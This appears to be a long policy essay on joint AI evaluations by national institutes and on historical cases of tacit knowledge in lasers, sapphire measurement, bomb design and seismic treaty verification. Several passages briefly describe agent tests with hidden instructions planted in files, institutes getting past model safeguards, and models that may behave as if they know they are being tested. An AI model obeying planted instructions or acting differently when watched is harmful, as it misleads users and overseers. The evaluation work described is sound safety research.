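Singapore, Japan and Britain led a joint exercise that tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. Participants translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to get a model to break its rules. Singapore ran the tests in every language. A third model rated each response as acceptable or not, and people who knew the language checked the ratings.

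Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, reported that the judge and the humans disagreed on 18.9% of the Japanese responses, 15.0% of the Telugu ones and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones. The rate was above 5% in six of the ten languages. Most often the judge had passed a response that opened with a warning and then helped anyway. In one example, a user has a lock of hair from a named man at a named address and asks about running a DNA test on it. The model mentioned the legal issues but also explained what the test would require. The judge accepted this because the answer was factual and came with a warning. The human annotator thought the amount of detail encouraged the user to go ahead. (Reasonable people could side with the judge on that one.)

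Local knowledge also mattered. Canada's institute handled Cantonese and assessed the responses from the standpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt involved T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, whose Canadian copyright expired at the start of 2016, so a model had no copyright reason to refuse. A lawyer could have pointed this out without an international exercise, but only if someone had thought to ask.

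The institutes refined their definitions of safe and unsafe behaviour as they worked, and added a "not applicable" label for responses that fitted neither. This small-scale calibration was incomplete, since the members still wanted better rubrics and found plenty of room for interpretation within a single language.

For the cyber part of the exercise, France supplied a benchmark it had developed for internal use, and Britain ran the benchmark's 13,000 prompts ten times each, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). So at least one government was willing to let a partner use an unpublished test. Having learned from the pilot, the members also fixed their prompts and software in advance. They reported that this made the review faster, but didn't say by how much.

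*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a paper on African evaluation projects, classes the exercise as "extractive collaboration". Singapore built the tools, ran the models and led the analysis, while Kenya labelled the Kiswahili responses and wrote the section about them. Kenya's work showed that the two models' scores in Kiswahili differed by up to 31 percentage points. But the Kenyans applied a scheme that was largely Singapore's, even though the members had discussed the categories of harm together. Evaluators can agree on what the evidence shows because one of them adopts the other's rules. That is efficient, and Kenya may have been happy with it, but Cai Cuihong said China would reject such an outcome.

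### Agents and broken test machines

The third exercise tested agents, and the Network published the results in July 2025, when its members met in Vancouver. The exercise was much bigger than the pilot. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists 70 contributors from nine participants, which did not include the United States.

Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two models acted as agents in nine languages, with simulated tools for jobs such as reading files and sending money. Some tasks were plainly malicious, while others were innocent but contained a trap, such as a hidden instruction in a file or a password among tweets the user wanted to post. Two other models and human annotators judged what the agents had done.

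UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that one AI judge disagreed with human graders in about 23% of cases on average and the other in about 28%. In each judge's worst language, the figures were 36% and 41%. In one task, the user asked an agent to move money out of stolen accounts, and the judges classed the request as harmless. In others, an agent began a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question. The human graders counted this as a failure because the agent had started the task, but some judges passed it because the task was unfinished.

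Judges that disagree with human annotators this often can't replace them. The judges were also more lenient than the annotators in most languages, which makes agents look safer than they are. In Mandarin, both judges were stricter. If an American team and a Chinese team each relied on one of these judges, they might therefore conclude that the same agent was safer in one language than in the other, when the difference came from the judge.

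The human annotators also disagreed with each other sometimes, for example about whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor without removing the name, or whether unblocking a website is always unsafe. Some forced every case into pass or fail, while others were more willing to write "not applicable". The institutes dealt with some of these differences by discussing them, but Seah and colleagues recommend settling the ambiguous cases before the test starts.

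It's hard to know how much the exchange contributed to these findings. The tasks came mostly from public datasets, and a single institute with enough money could have hired annotators for nine languages. The Network provided native speakers who already understood evaluation, and divided the work among them. That is useful, but it is more like pooling money than sharing knowledge that can only be passed on through direct contact.

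Britain led the part on hacking. Teams from Britain, Australia and the European Union's AI Office ran two open-weight models, labelled E and F in the report, on two public sets of capture-the-flag tasks. Each model had ten attempts at each task. Institutes from Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the transcripts.

Many of the failures involved faulty test environments. On one benchmark, a keyword search found signs of trouble, such as missing files or timeouts, in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. In one task the agent had to download a file from the internet, and both models failed all ten times. An evaluator could open the file in an ordinary browser, so the fault probably lay in the test machine's connection. In another task, the instructions referred to "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py". Seah and colleagues blame that mistake for four failures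 in ten attempts.

A keyword search only shows that a problem turned up somewhere in the attempt, so the 40% isn't a measure of how many failures the faults caused. A better model might have worked around the problem, for example by listing the files in the folder. Still, an evaluator who looked only at the final score would have underestimated both models, perhaps by a lot.

Sceptics can also cite this example, because the wrong file name was in a public benchmark, where anyone could have spotted it. The institutes found it by reading transcripts, and a single institute running the test alone would have found it just as well. The United States did not take part in the exercise but contributed to it, because the teams used CAISI's own version of one of the benchmarks, Cybench, which CAISI had posted on the code-sharing site GitHub.

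The Network had learned from the pilot that small differences in method can have a large effect, but most of those tested in the third exercise did not. Rewording the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools made no significant difference to the success rate, and doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, mattered for Model E but hardly at all for Model F. (UK AISI's online summary swaps the two models, but the full report has them the right way round.) Evaluators can't easily tell in advance which small differences will matter, which is a reason to compare runs.

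### What the members have agreed

The Network then turned to writing down what it had learned. Its members met in San Diego in December 2025, gave Britain the job of coordinator and dropped "safety" from the group's name, as the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight points on which the members agreed:

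- Decide what an evaluation is for before developing or running it.
- Explain methods and choices well enough for others to repeat the work.
- Decide whether to measure a model's best performance or its performance in expected use, and set up the test accordingly.
- Check the quality of results, for example by reading transcripts, even when resources are short.
- Describe each evaluation separately.
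- Make the main findings clear to non-specialists.
- Give estimates of uncertainty, and design tests with real use in mind.
- Consider different languages and cultures.

Several of these look like lessons from the joint tests, but none is surprising, and a careful evaluator could have written most of the list without taking part in the tests. NIST says the consensus reflects many of CAISI's efforts, including the benchmark guide it released for public comment. To that extent, the members endorsed a publicly available American document. Their endorsement still has some value, because evaluators in ten jurisdictions are more likely to follow advice that their own governments helped to write.

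The participants in the joint tests had not agreed on whether an evaluation needs a risk model, what evaluators should do first when time and money are short, or how much information they should share. An American official would want to discuss similar questions with a Chinese one.

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first full guidance document, and its members met again in Seoul. The Network's *Best Practice* (2026) is more practical than the San Diego list. For example, it suggests that evaluators divide a benchmark into three parts: a handful of items for experimenting, 70–80% for tuning prompts, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score only. This stops them from tuning prompts to suit the questions they report results on.

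The guidance also tells evaluators to record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why. Papers usually leave these records out. If evaluators published them, the case for exchanges would be weaker.

But the document doesn't cover tests of safeguards or the interpretation of results, and it leaves most of the problems specific to testing agents to other publications. Twenty months after the Network's founding, its members had a shared guide to running a benchmark but no shared public account of when a score should cause concern. They may have made more progress in private. If they haven't, that's a bad sign for the calibration argument, because these governments get on well and have met repeatedly.

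UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) names agents as a priority for the next round of guidance. It mentions no fourth joint exercise by the Network, although the American and British institutes have continued joint tests of models, including Kimi K3.

### Testing models before release

Those two institutes were already working together during the 2024 pilot on models that outsiders couldn't access. They tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024 and OpenAI's o1 before its release that December.

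These tests were not fully joint. According to the report on Claude (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), each institute ran its own evaluations, and the two worked together on methods and interpretation. (Both were called the AI Safety Institute then.) The US institute published results from three public test sets: questions about practical biology, the 40 hacking tasks in Cybench, and a set of machine-learning problems.

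The British brought more material of their own. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes 47 British hacking tasks, 32 of them private, and a private set of software and reasoning tests. Both institutes also tested the model's safeguards and could usually get past them. The British studied biology as well but did not publish their findings, which they may have shared with their American colleagues.

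The o1 results show why two sets of tests can be better than one. The table compares the share of hacking tasks that o1 solved in at least one of ten attempts with the share solved by the best older model each institute tested.

| Tasks | o1 | Best older model |
|---|---|---|
| American: Cybench | 45% | 35% |
| British: "technical non-expert" level | 79% | 90% |
| British: "cybersecurity apprentice" level | 46% | 46% |

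An official who saw only the American result might have concluded that o1 was a step up in hacking ability, while one who saw only the British results might have concluded that it wasn't. The tests used few tasks, so neither should have been very confident. Once the joint report was published, anyone could compare the results. Before then, the results weren't public, so the institutes could learn of each other's only through direct contact.

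They also had to solve practical problems quickly. The early version of o1 often made errors when it called tools or formatted its output, so US AISI and UK AISI (2024) changed their prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover. Some faults remained after the first full run, so the staff returned to their practice tasks, made more repairs and ran everything again. On the American side, experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, whom few private testers could consult, read the transcripts and commented on how realistic the tasks were.

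Access to unreleased models came from the companies, not from the exchange between governments. In August 2024 the American institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and NIST said it would work closely with the British institute on feedback to the companies. Each institute could have tested alone, so the exchange added value by letting them do more testing in a short period and check each other's interpretation.

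The arrangement later deepened. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that the company gave both institutes access to its systems at various stages of development. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, OpenAI provided, among other things, versions of its models that don't refuse requests and the reasoning of the programs that monitor its models. CAISI found two new security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI fixed within one business day. UK AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's protections against biological misuse. A foreign evaluator could learn from these accounts that such access is valuable, but couldn't use them to test anything.

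### Would publishing the logs have been enough?

The GSM8K repair is the clearest documented benefit of an evaluation exchange, but the teams may not have needed to be in contact to make it. They found the fault by reading code and logs, so an outsider could have found it the same way if all three teams had put theirs online. Some laser builders who had only papers to work from failed because they lacked tacit knowledge, but the repair required no knowledge of that kind.

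When Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, it published a GSM8K score of 96.8%, also with eight worked examples. Anyone in Singapore who looked up that score would have had reason to doubt the 89.9%.

Defenders answer that nobody looks for a discrepancy until two teams compare their runs. A program with a bad parser still runs and produces a believable number, so the person who wrote it moves on. Outside researchers have little reason to read a thousand school maths problems in someone else's logs, and if they notice that two papers disagree, they can assume the settings were different. The weekly meetings gave the three teams a reason to look for discrepancies, and counterparts who were expected to answer questions.

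CAISI compared its GLM-5.2 scores with Z.ai's, so "nobody looks" is too strong, though it is a believable account of how people behave. In its 2026 guidance, the Network tells all evaluators to do something similar, by comparing a small early run with the developer's scores or other published results and investigating any large difference. A team that followed this advice would probably have caught Singapore's problem on its own. The Network learned this through contact between governments and then published it, so the next pair of governments will gain less from repeating the exercise.

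The advice works only if there is a published score. Britain's 32 private hacking tasks had none when the institute first used them. If a parser had thrown away 6% of the correct answers on those tasks, the institute would have had no outside figure to check against. A second team could have found the error by running the same tasks independently, but Britain would have had to share them, as France did with its benchmark in 2025. So contact is most useful for checking private tests, which evaluators are least likely to share with a rival.

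All of this evidence comes from reports the institutes wrote about their own cooperation, and they had an interest in its success. Nobody tested how long a fourth team would take to find the fault without help, using the full code and logs. The team might have found it in a day, or might never have started looking. The pilot shows that contact can expose a fault quickly, but it doesn't show that publication would have failed to do so.

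### From partners to rivals

The United States and China could repeat the 2024 pilot without much trouble. For example, CAISI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory could each run GLM-5.3 on a public benchmark and swap their code and logs. Because the model's weights are public, each side could check the other's logs by rerunning the test. The model would serve as a shared reference, much as a jointly measured nuclear explosion did for Soviet and American scientists. Each side would want to run the other's code on an isolated machine, but teams that test hacking agents already have many of these machines.

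American and Chinese testers would probably find a bug or two, but they are less certain to correct it gracefully. Singapore lost nothing by admitting that its first score was wrong. But both the American and Chinese governments care about CAISI's estimates of how many months a Chinese model trails the American ones, and an official may be reluctant to tell superiors that the gap was partly a parsing error. Still, disagreements over parsing errors are among the easiest to settle, because anyone can run the repaired program.

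A gap like the one on SQuAD 2.0 would cause more trouble. A Chinese evaluator could object that CAISI had worked harder on its prompts for American models, and CAISI would find it hard to prove otherwise. The objection would have some basis, since the American and British institutes said in their 2024 report that they had particularly optimised their agents for the Claude models, and warned that this could create arbitrary differences in performance. Direct contact might help, because each side could say how it would prompt its own country's models. A public page of instructions, like the one from Z.ai that CAISI used, might also help.

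Joint tests of safeguards would be harder still. The allies argued about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor, even though they start from fairly similar ideas of what counts as harm. Some Chinese tests cover damage to the national image, which American evaluators don't want to measure. The two sides could avoid that problem by testing only for dangers both recognise, such as help with biological weapons, but then the limits on sharing sensitive questions would apply.

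The tests of unreleased models offer no precedent for a US–China exercise, because they depend on the companies' consent. An early exercise would therefore have to use public models and public tasks, for which published research can replace most of what direct contact provides. It would still take little effort, since the 2024 pilot took three teams only about two months. A similar pilot would show whether American and Chinese evaluators can correct each other's mistakes before they attempt more important work.

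## Lasers, sapphire and bomb design: when written instructions were not enough

Most of the evidence that some skills can't be learned by reading comes from physics laboratories. In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a gas laser that ran at atmospheric pressure, about twice the pressure anyone else had managed. A laser needs an even electric discharge, but in a gas at high pressure the current tends to jump across in a single arc. The Canadians sent the current across the laser's axis in pulses too short for an arc to form. Physicists called the device the TEA laser, for "transversely excited atmospheric". The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days, but people who had only read about it found it much harder.

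### Seven laboratories and a laser

In the summer of 1971 the sociologist Harry Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, reported that nobody he had spoken to had succeeded using written sources alone, even when those included unpublished reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits, phone calls or staff who moved between them. Collins also heard of two attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser, and both failed.

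Some of the missing knowledge was very simple. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gives the example of a large, heavy capacitor, which stores charge. The circuit diagram was correct but didn't show distances, so a builder working from it would naturally put the capacitor on the bench. The wire to the top electrode would then be too long, and its inductance (its resistance to sudden changes in current) would stop the laser from working. A builder who had visited another laboratory would have seen the capacitor in a metal frame, right next to the electrode.

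One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A laboratory that took this seriously couldn't make them at all. Another British group filed the shapes roughly from templates, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that one conversation between British laboratories could have saved about six months and £2,000, but a paper could have saved as much by stating that rough electrodes were good enough.

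Many attempts to build the laser failed even after a visit, partly because the people with working lasers didn't know which features mattered. One of them had four theories of how the device worked, all of which contradicted each other.

The papers may have been inadequate on purpose. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article contains enough to prove that the authors have done the work, but "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". The study therefore shows that those papers were inadequate, not that any paper would have been. Collins mentions a far more detailed later article, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. An American university group decided to build the laser from it, but began by phoning the authors to check the measurements, and changed the electrode material because of the call. The group hadn't finished when Collins published,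 so the best test of a good paper has no result. He also warns that he chose a new, experimental field because it would illustrate his point well.

The study also shows how an exchange between rivals can fail. The British universities competed with each other, and although none of them refused a visitor, some hosts would answer questions without volunteering anything. A visitor who didn't know what to ask learned very little. The exception was a government defence laboratory, which Collins calls Grimbledon. It was so far ahead of the universities that it had nothing to fear from helping them. Even so, nearly every laboratory preferred to help people who had something to offer in return. CAISI may be as far ahead on testing methods as Grimbledon was on lasers, but its government feels less secure about AI in general, and Chinese visitors could easily have their questions answered without being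 told what they didn't know to ask.

### Russian sapphire in Glasgow

Collins's other famous case involves scientists from countries that had been enemies until recently. For about 20 years Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University had reported remarkable measurements of sapphire crystals. The group was measuring the quality factor, or Q, which describes how slowly a vibration dies away. A bell that rings for a long time has a high Q. If an object vibrates *f* times a second, the time its vibration takes to fall to half its original size is

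t = Q × ln 2 / (π × f).

The crystals vibrated about 40,000 times a second. The Russians reported a Q of up to 400 million, meaning the vibration would take about 37 minutes to halve. Until the summer of 1999, nobody outside Moscow had measured a Q above about 50 million, at which the vibration would halve in less than five minutes. Physicists wanted to know who was right because they were choosing a mirror material for gravitational-wave detectors, and a higher Q means less noise.

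*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes why Western physicists were unsure about the Russian measurements. Some suspected that the Russians had special crystals, perhaps grown for the military, and the Russians did nothing to clear this up. But errors in this experiment usually make Q too low. The crystal hangs from a thread in a vacuum chamber and can lose energy through the thread, the clamp or the remaining air, while very few accidents could add energy at exactly the right frequency. So a high reading was more believable than a low one, unless somebody was cheating.

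A Glasgow University group spent a week in Moscow in the summer of 1998, and a Russian physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. They didn't get a high reading on either visit. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the Glasgow group tried 20 different suspensions with it over three weeks but got no reading above 20 million. When the group emailed him, he checked his notebooks and replied that the piece wasn't as good as he had said.

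The Glasgow physicists still believed Checkhov when most people would have become suspicious, because they had watched him work and he had correctly predicted which changes would make things better or worse. He came back in the summer of 1999 with another piece of sapphire, and after a week and about 90 hours in the laboratory, they measured a Q of over 100 million. An American-grown crystal gave a similar result, which made it unlikely that the result depended on using Russian crystals. A member of the Glasgow group later repeated the measurement at Stanford without a Russian present.

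Checkhov had taught the Glasgow group several practical tricks. He used a much shorter thread than they did, because a short thread is less likely to vibrate in step with the crystal and drain its energy. For trial runs he used a poorer vacuum, which halved the pumping time from two and a half hours. He replaced their piano wire with fine silk and greased it, sometimes by running it across his nose or behind his ear. The group found that only some people had suitable skin, and their notebook recorded a switch "from George-grease back to Fred-grease".

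They thought patience was the most important thing they had learned. Before the visits, if several runs in a morning gave the same Q, they were tempted to accept it as the answer. Checkhov would spend days making tiny adjustments before he believed a reading.

Some of this was already in print. In a book published in English in 1985, the Russians wrote that a fatty film, such as pork fat, was important where the thread touched the crystal, and they included a diagram showing a very short thread. But readers could take the diagram as just a sketch, and the right amount of pork fat is hard to describe in a book. Personal contact wasn't strictly necessary, since an Australian group briefly reported in July 1999 that it had reproduced the Russian results independently, using tungsten wire.

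Elicitation is more like measuring sapphire than building a laser, because it is obvious whether a laser works. A careless evaluator will usually underestimate what a model can do, and several similar scores in a row can look like the model's limit when they really reflect the evaluator's. The comparison is imperfect, because a model can also score too high by remembering the answers or cheating, which a sapphire crystal can't do. An evaluator who believes a better score is possible will keep trying longer. In the sapphire case, that belief came from meeting the Russians, a year before anyone in Glasgow saw the result.

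### Designing a bomb from the library

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that tacit knowledge matters even in nuclear weapons design, which rests on some of the most thoroughly studied physics there is. They concluded that nuclear weapons could be partly "uninvented". If everybody stopped designing them for a couple of generations, the skill might be lost even though the textbooks survived, and anyone who wanted the weapons back would have to redo much of the original work.

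In *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie reports that the physicists who planned the Los Alamos laboratory, where the United States developed the first atomic bombs, expected the design work to be fairly easy. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer thought that three experienced people, and perhaps three younger ones, could solve the theoretical problems. Less than three years after the planners drew up their first modest designs for the laboratory, it had about 3,000 technical staff, many of them doing practical engineering that the physicists had underestimated.

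MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of the American weapons laboratories. The designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but insisted they still needed judgment to know when to trust the programs. A new designer took about five years to become useful and learned by working beside senior colleagues. One designer had tried to put everything into a classified textbook and found that he couldn't.

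The Soviet Union is a further test because its spies obtained a detailed description of the first American bomb design. Mackenzie and Spinardi note in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that Soviet scientists set out to copy it and still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original.

The four years in that comparison don't show how long the design alone would have taken, because the Soviet Union also had to produce the nuclear material, in a country the war had devastated. MacKenzie concedes this. He also concedes that many weapons designers opposed a ban on nuclear testing, which gave them a reason to say that computers couldn't replace experience. But he found that those who favoured a ban didn't deny the role of tacit knowledge. Most of the designers had worked on sophisticated weapons, and MacKenzie couldn't rule out that a crude one would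 need much less skill.

The American government had already run an experiment on that question. In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began the Nth Country Experiment to find out whether a country with limited resources could design a credible nuclear weapon without classified information. It gave the job to two young physicists with new PhDs, and a third joined later. According to the National Security Archive (2025), they had to communicate with their supervising committee in writing, because the managers were afraid that "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions" would give something away. (The managers evidently believed in tacit communication.)

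After about three years of part-time work, the physicists had a design. Fulton called it workable in a State Department memo, *Briefing on Nth Country Study*. The physicists learned this only after finishing a long tour of secret briefings.

This is a serious problem for the view that reading can't replace contact, but the physicists had some advantages over a typical reader. The laboratory's James Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, since these were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They also had some expert help. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026), they could describe a test they wanted to run, and anonymous weapons designers would calculate the result and send it back. Nobody built the weapon, so the experiment didn't test the skills needed to build it.

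An isolated AI evaluation team is better placed in one respect, because it can download a model and run an experiment instead of asking anonymous experts how it would turn out. The sceptics' claim that a competent body can learn by reading and practising therefore looks stronger for AI evaluation than for bomb design.

The experiment is compatible with MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument, because they claimed only that tacit knowledge had to be recreated, not that recreating it was impossible. Three clever people recreated much of it in three years. But that is a long time in AI. Three years before Z.ai released GLM-5.3, the US government had no AI testing institute. If a team needs three years to work out how to test today's models, those models will be out of use by the time it can test them well.

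### Not written down, or impossible to write down

Collins divided tacit knowledge into five kinds. The table below lists them with examples from his two studies, some of which would fit more than one row. He wasn't writing about AI, so the last column is an extrapolation.

| Kind of knowledge | In the laboratory | In AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed: experts keep it back, or a journal has no room for it | A poorer vacuum is fine for trial runs | Which prompts failed |
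| Mismatched salience: the expert doesn't think to mention it, and the learner doesn't think to ask | The thread should be very short | How the software picks out the final answer |
| Ostensive: people have to be shown | How much grease is enough | What a borderline answer looks like |
| Unrecognised: the expert doesn't realise that it matters | The inductance of a laser's transformer | A default setting that nobody has ever changed |
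| Uncognizable: people can do it, but perhaps nobody can ever explain how | Speaking one's native language | Possibly a shared sense of what counts as harm |

Collins made the distinction clearer in his 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*. He called knowledge "relational" if people could write it down but haven't, because of secrecy, lack of space or failure to notice what the reader needs. He distinguished this from bodily skill, such as balancing on a bicycle, and from collective knowledge, which people acquire by living in a society. In a review of the book, Taber (2013) classes the craft knowledge that is hard to move between laboratories as collective. That is hard to reconcile with the sapphire study, in which Collins found no sign that the Moscow and Glasgow groups had exchanged anything uncognizable. The groups already shared the language of physics, and most of what Checkhov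 taught could have gone into a long, unusual appendix.

Elicitation looks mostly relational, since a team could publish the prompts it tried, the tools it gave the model and the hours it spent. Deciding when to stop is harder to explain, but Collins sensibly suggests that scientists report how difficult a measurement was, for example that the first success took 17 months and 165 attempts, and that a new sample now takes about seven. An evaluator could similarly report that the team tried 60 prompts over three weeks and that the last 30 gained nothing. From that, a reader in Shanghai could learn some of Checkhov's patience without a visit.

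Broken tasks, such as the one with the misnamed file, are easy to describe once someone has found them. Finding them takes suspicion, which people probably develop by reading many transcripts, but a checklist can cover the common faults.

Reading transcripts is more like judging the grease on a thread, because an experienced reader may notice that a model has stopped trying, or is behaving as if it knows it's in a test, before being able to say what gave it away. The evaluator still has an advantage over the physicist, because a transcript is text and an expert can mark the suspicious line and write a comment beside it. A few hundred transcripts annotated this way might replace much of an apprenticeship.

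Judging severity is the hardest skill to put in writing. The allied annotators had rubrics and still disagreed. If such judgments depend on what a society regards as harmful, the skill is partly collective, and a two-day meeting is also a poor way to learn it. Officials can at least use the meeting to find out where they disagree, a more modest and probably more useful aim.

### Exact copies

One British group built what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, but the copy failed, and the group couldn't find the difference and gave up. AI evaluators mostly don't have this problem, because a computer can check in seconds whether two files are identical. Two teams can run the same code on the same model weights without worrying about physical details such as whose skin the grease came from in the sapphire measurements.

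Results can still vary a little, because models answer partly at random and different chips round numbers differently. But if two teams run the same code enough times, their average scores should be close. Collins lists several ways a difficult experiment becomes routine, including packaging the procedure into ready-made equipment. The British institute's Inspect software already does some of this for AI evaluation.

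So when evaluators share the code, the logs and the model, they need less contact to reproduce an existing result than the laser and sapphire studies suggest. The studies are a better guide when something is missing. For example, a team in Shanghai without CAISI's modified ExploitBench code is in roughly the same position as the laser builders working from a circuit diagram.

Someone can run a complete copy of a program correctly without knowing which of its thousand lines affects the score, as the GSM8K discrepancy showed. Similarly, a log records everything the model wrote, but not that the evaluator looked at the first 20 transcripts, became suspicious and changed the tools. Evaluators don't usually record these decisions themselves, yet the Glasgow group learned most from watching Checkhov decide what to try next.

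This matters most when a new model comes out. The settings that got the best performance from GLM-5.2 may be wrong for its successor, and an evaluator who has only copied them won't know how to find better ones. A fair test of whether Shanghai had learned CAISI's methods would therefore use a model that neither team had seen.

### Reproducing AI research from the paper

*PaperBench* (2025), by Starace, Jaffe and colleagues at OpenAI, tested whether AI agents could reproduce 20 papers from a leading machine-learning conference without using the original authors' code. The original authors helped draw up marking schemes that split the work into 8,316 items. The best agent scored 21% on average. On three of the papers, people with or studying for PhDs in machine learning scored 41% after 48 hours of work, counting the best of three attempts, while the best agent scored 27%.

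Capable people scored 41%, which suggests that AI papers don't contain instructions a specialist can simply follow. But a lack of tacit knowledge doesn't explain the whole shortfall. Reproducing months of research takes time even for someone who knows exactly what to do, and participants had only 48 hours. They also couldn't phone the authors, so the study can't show how much a conversation would have helped. The organisers did give everyone extra notes clarifying points in each paper, which suggests that the papers had gaps and that a few more pages could fill some of them.

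The agents in that study are now badly out of date, so their 21% is almost no guide to what agents can do at the end of 2026. Rerunning an evaluation is also easier than reproducing a research paper, because the tester usually has the benchmark and often the model, as CAISI did when it checked its setup against Z.ai's scores.

Better agents also weaken the argument for exchanges by speeding up trial and error. Tacit knowledge is valuable largely because it takes so much trial and error to rediscover. The Glasgow group spent three weeks on 20 suspensions, while an agent could try several hundred prompts overnight and keep notes on all of them. If that becomes the normal way to do elicitation, evaluators will have less tacit knowledge to pass on in person, and what they know will be easier to publish.

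The agent still needs some idea of what it's aiming for. A physicist told Collins that a helium-neon laser took so much patience to start that nobody would believe it could work without already knowing that it did, but "once you know it will go you can do it." A published score can likewise show an evaluator that a result is achievable, provided the evaluator believes it. If a Chinese team gets a lower score than CAISI reports, it can keep searching for the missing points or decide that the Americans made a mistake. The Glasgow physicists kept searching after months of failure because they had spent two weeks working alongside the Russians, and a longer appendix might not have persuaded them to continue.

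## Soviet and American measurement of nuclear tests: agreeing what a reading means

In the 1970s and 1980s, the American and Soviet governments could record the same underground nuclear test on their seismographs, get much the same reading, and disagree about what it meant. American officials thought that readings from Kazakhstan showed the Soviet Union breaking a treaty, and Soviet officials denied it. The case is a good test of the claim that rivals need direct contact to calibrate their measurements, because seismologists had already published most of the relevant science by the time the two governments measured each other's explosions in 1988.

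### The limit and the formula

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in July 1974, limited underground nuclear tests to a yield of 150 kilotons, the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT and roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The limit had little scientific basis. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that the head of the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and that Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Before the Soviets could reply, Henry Kissinger learned that the defence secretary wouldn't accept less than 150, and raised the American offer. Because bomb designers can't predict a yield exactly, the negotiators also allowed each side one or two slight, accidental breaches a year. Both governments began observing the limit in April 1976, although neither had ratified the treaty.

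An explosion of that size shakes seismographs all over the world. Seismologists measure the P wave, the pressure wave that reaches a distant station first, and calculate a magnitude from it:

m = log(A/T) + C

A is the height of the wave in nanometres, T is the length of one cycle in seconds, and C corrects for the station's distance from the explosion. Seismologists average the magnitudes from many stations and then use a second formula to get from magnitude to yield:

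m = a + b log Y

Y is the yield in kilotons, and the logarithm is to base 10. The constant a is the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion, since log 1 is zero, and b is the amount by which the magnitude rises when the yield grows tenfold. To find the yield, an analyst turns the formula round:

Y = 10^((m − a)/b)

Seismologists find a and b by plotting explosions whose yields they already know. The Americans could plot their own tests in Nevada and some French tests in the Sahara, but they had no Soviet test of known yield.

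### Hot rock and cold rock

This mattered because the rock under Nevada is unusual. The Office of Technology Assessment, which did technical research for the US Congress, explains in *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) that Nevada is geologically young, and that the rock deep beneath the test site is hot and possibly partly molten, so it absorbs much of the P wave's energy. The main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, stands on old, cold, solid rock that transmits the wave well. The same bomb therefore looks bigger on distant seismometers if it goes off in Kazakhstan.

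*The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions* (Khalturin, Rautian and Richards, 1998) quotes a formula for each site, for explosions in hard rock below the water table. The table uses the constants from these formulas to calculate the yield that a magnitude of 6.1 would indicate at each site.

| | Nevada | Semipalatinsk |
|---|---|---|
| a | 3.92 | 4.45 |
| b | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| (6.1 − a)/b | 2.69 | 2.20 |
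| Yield at magnitude 6.1 | 491 kilotons | 158 kilotons |
| Magnitude of a 150-kiloton test | 5.68 | 6.08 |

An analyst who used the Nevada constants for a Soviet test would estimate its yield at more than three times the legal limit. With the right constants, the estimate would be 5% over the limit, which is far too small an excess to be sure of. Small differences in magnitude also matter. At Semipalatinsk, adding 0.1 to the magnitude raises the estimated yield by 36%, so a reading of 6.2 would mean 215 kilotons and a reading of 6.0 would mean 117.

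Even careful scientists can use different constants for the same place. In *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR*, Sykes (1991) derived a = 4.48 and b = 0.79 for the south-western part of the main Soviet testing area, which makes a magnitude of 6.1 equivalent to only 112 kilotons. Scientists also have to agree on how to calculate a magnitude before they can agree on what it means. Sykes had recalculated the magnitudes with a correction for each recording station, so his 6.1 may not be quite the same reading as another scientist's 6.1.

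The American government could have learned about the problem from its own tests. In 1965 it exploded an 80-kiloton bomb on an Alaskan island, where the rock is also cooler than in Nevada. Van der Vink and Paine report that the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons for that test.

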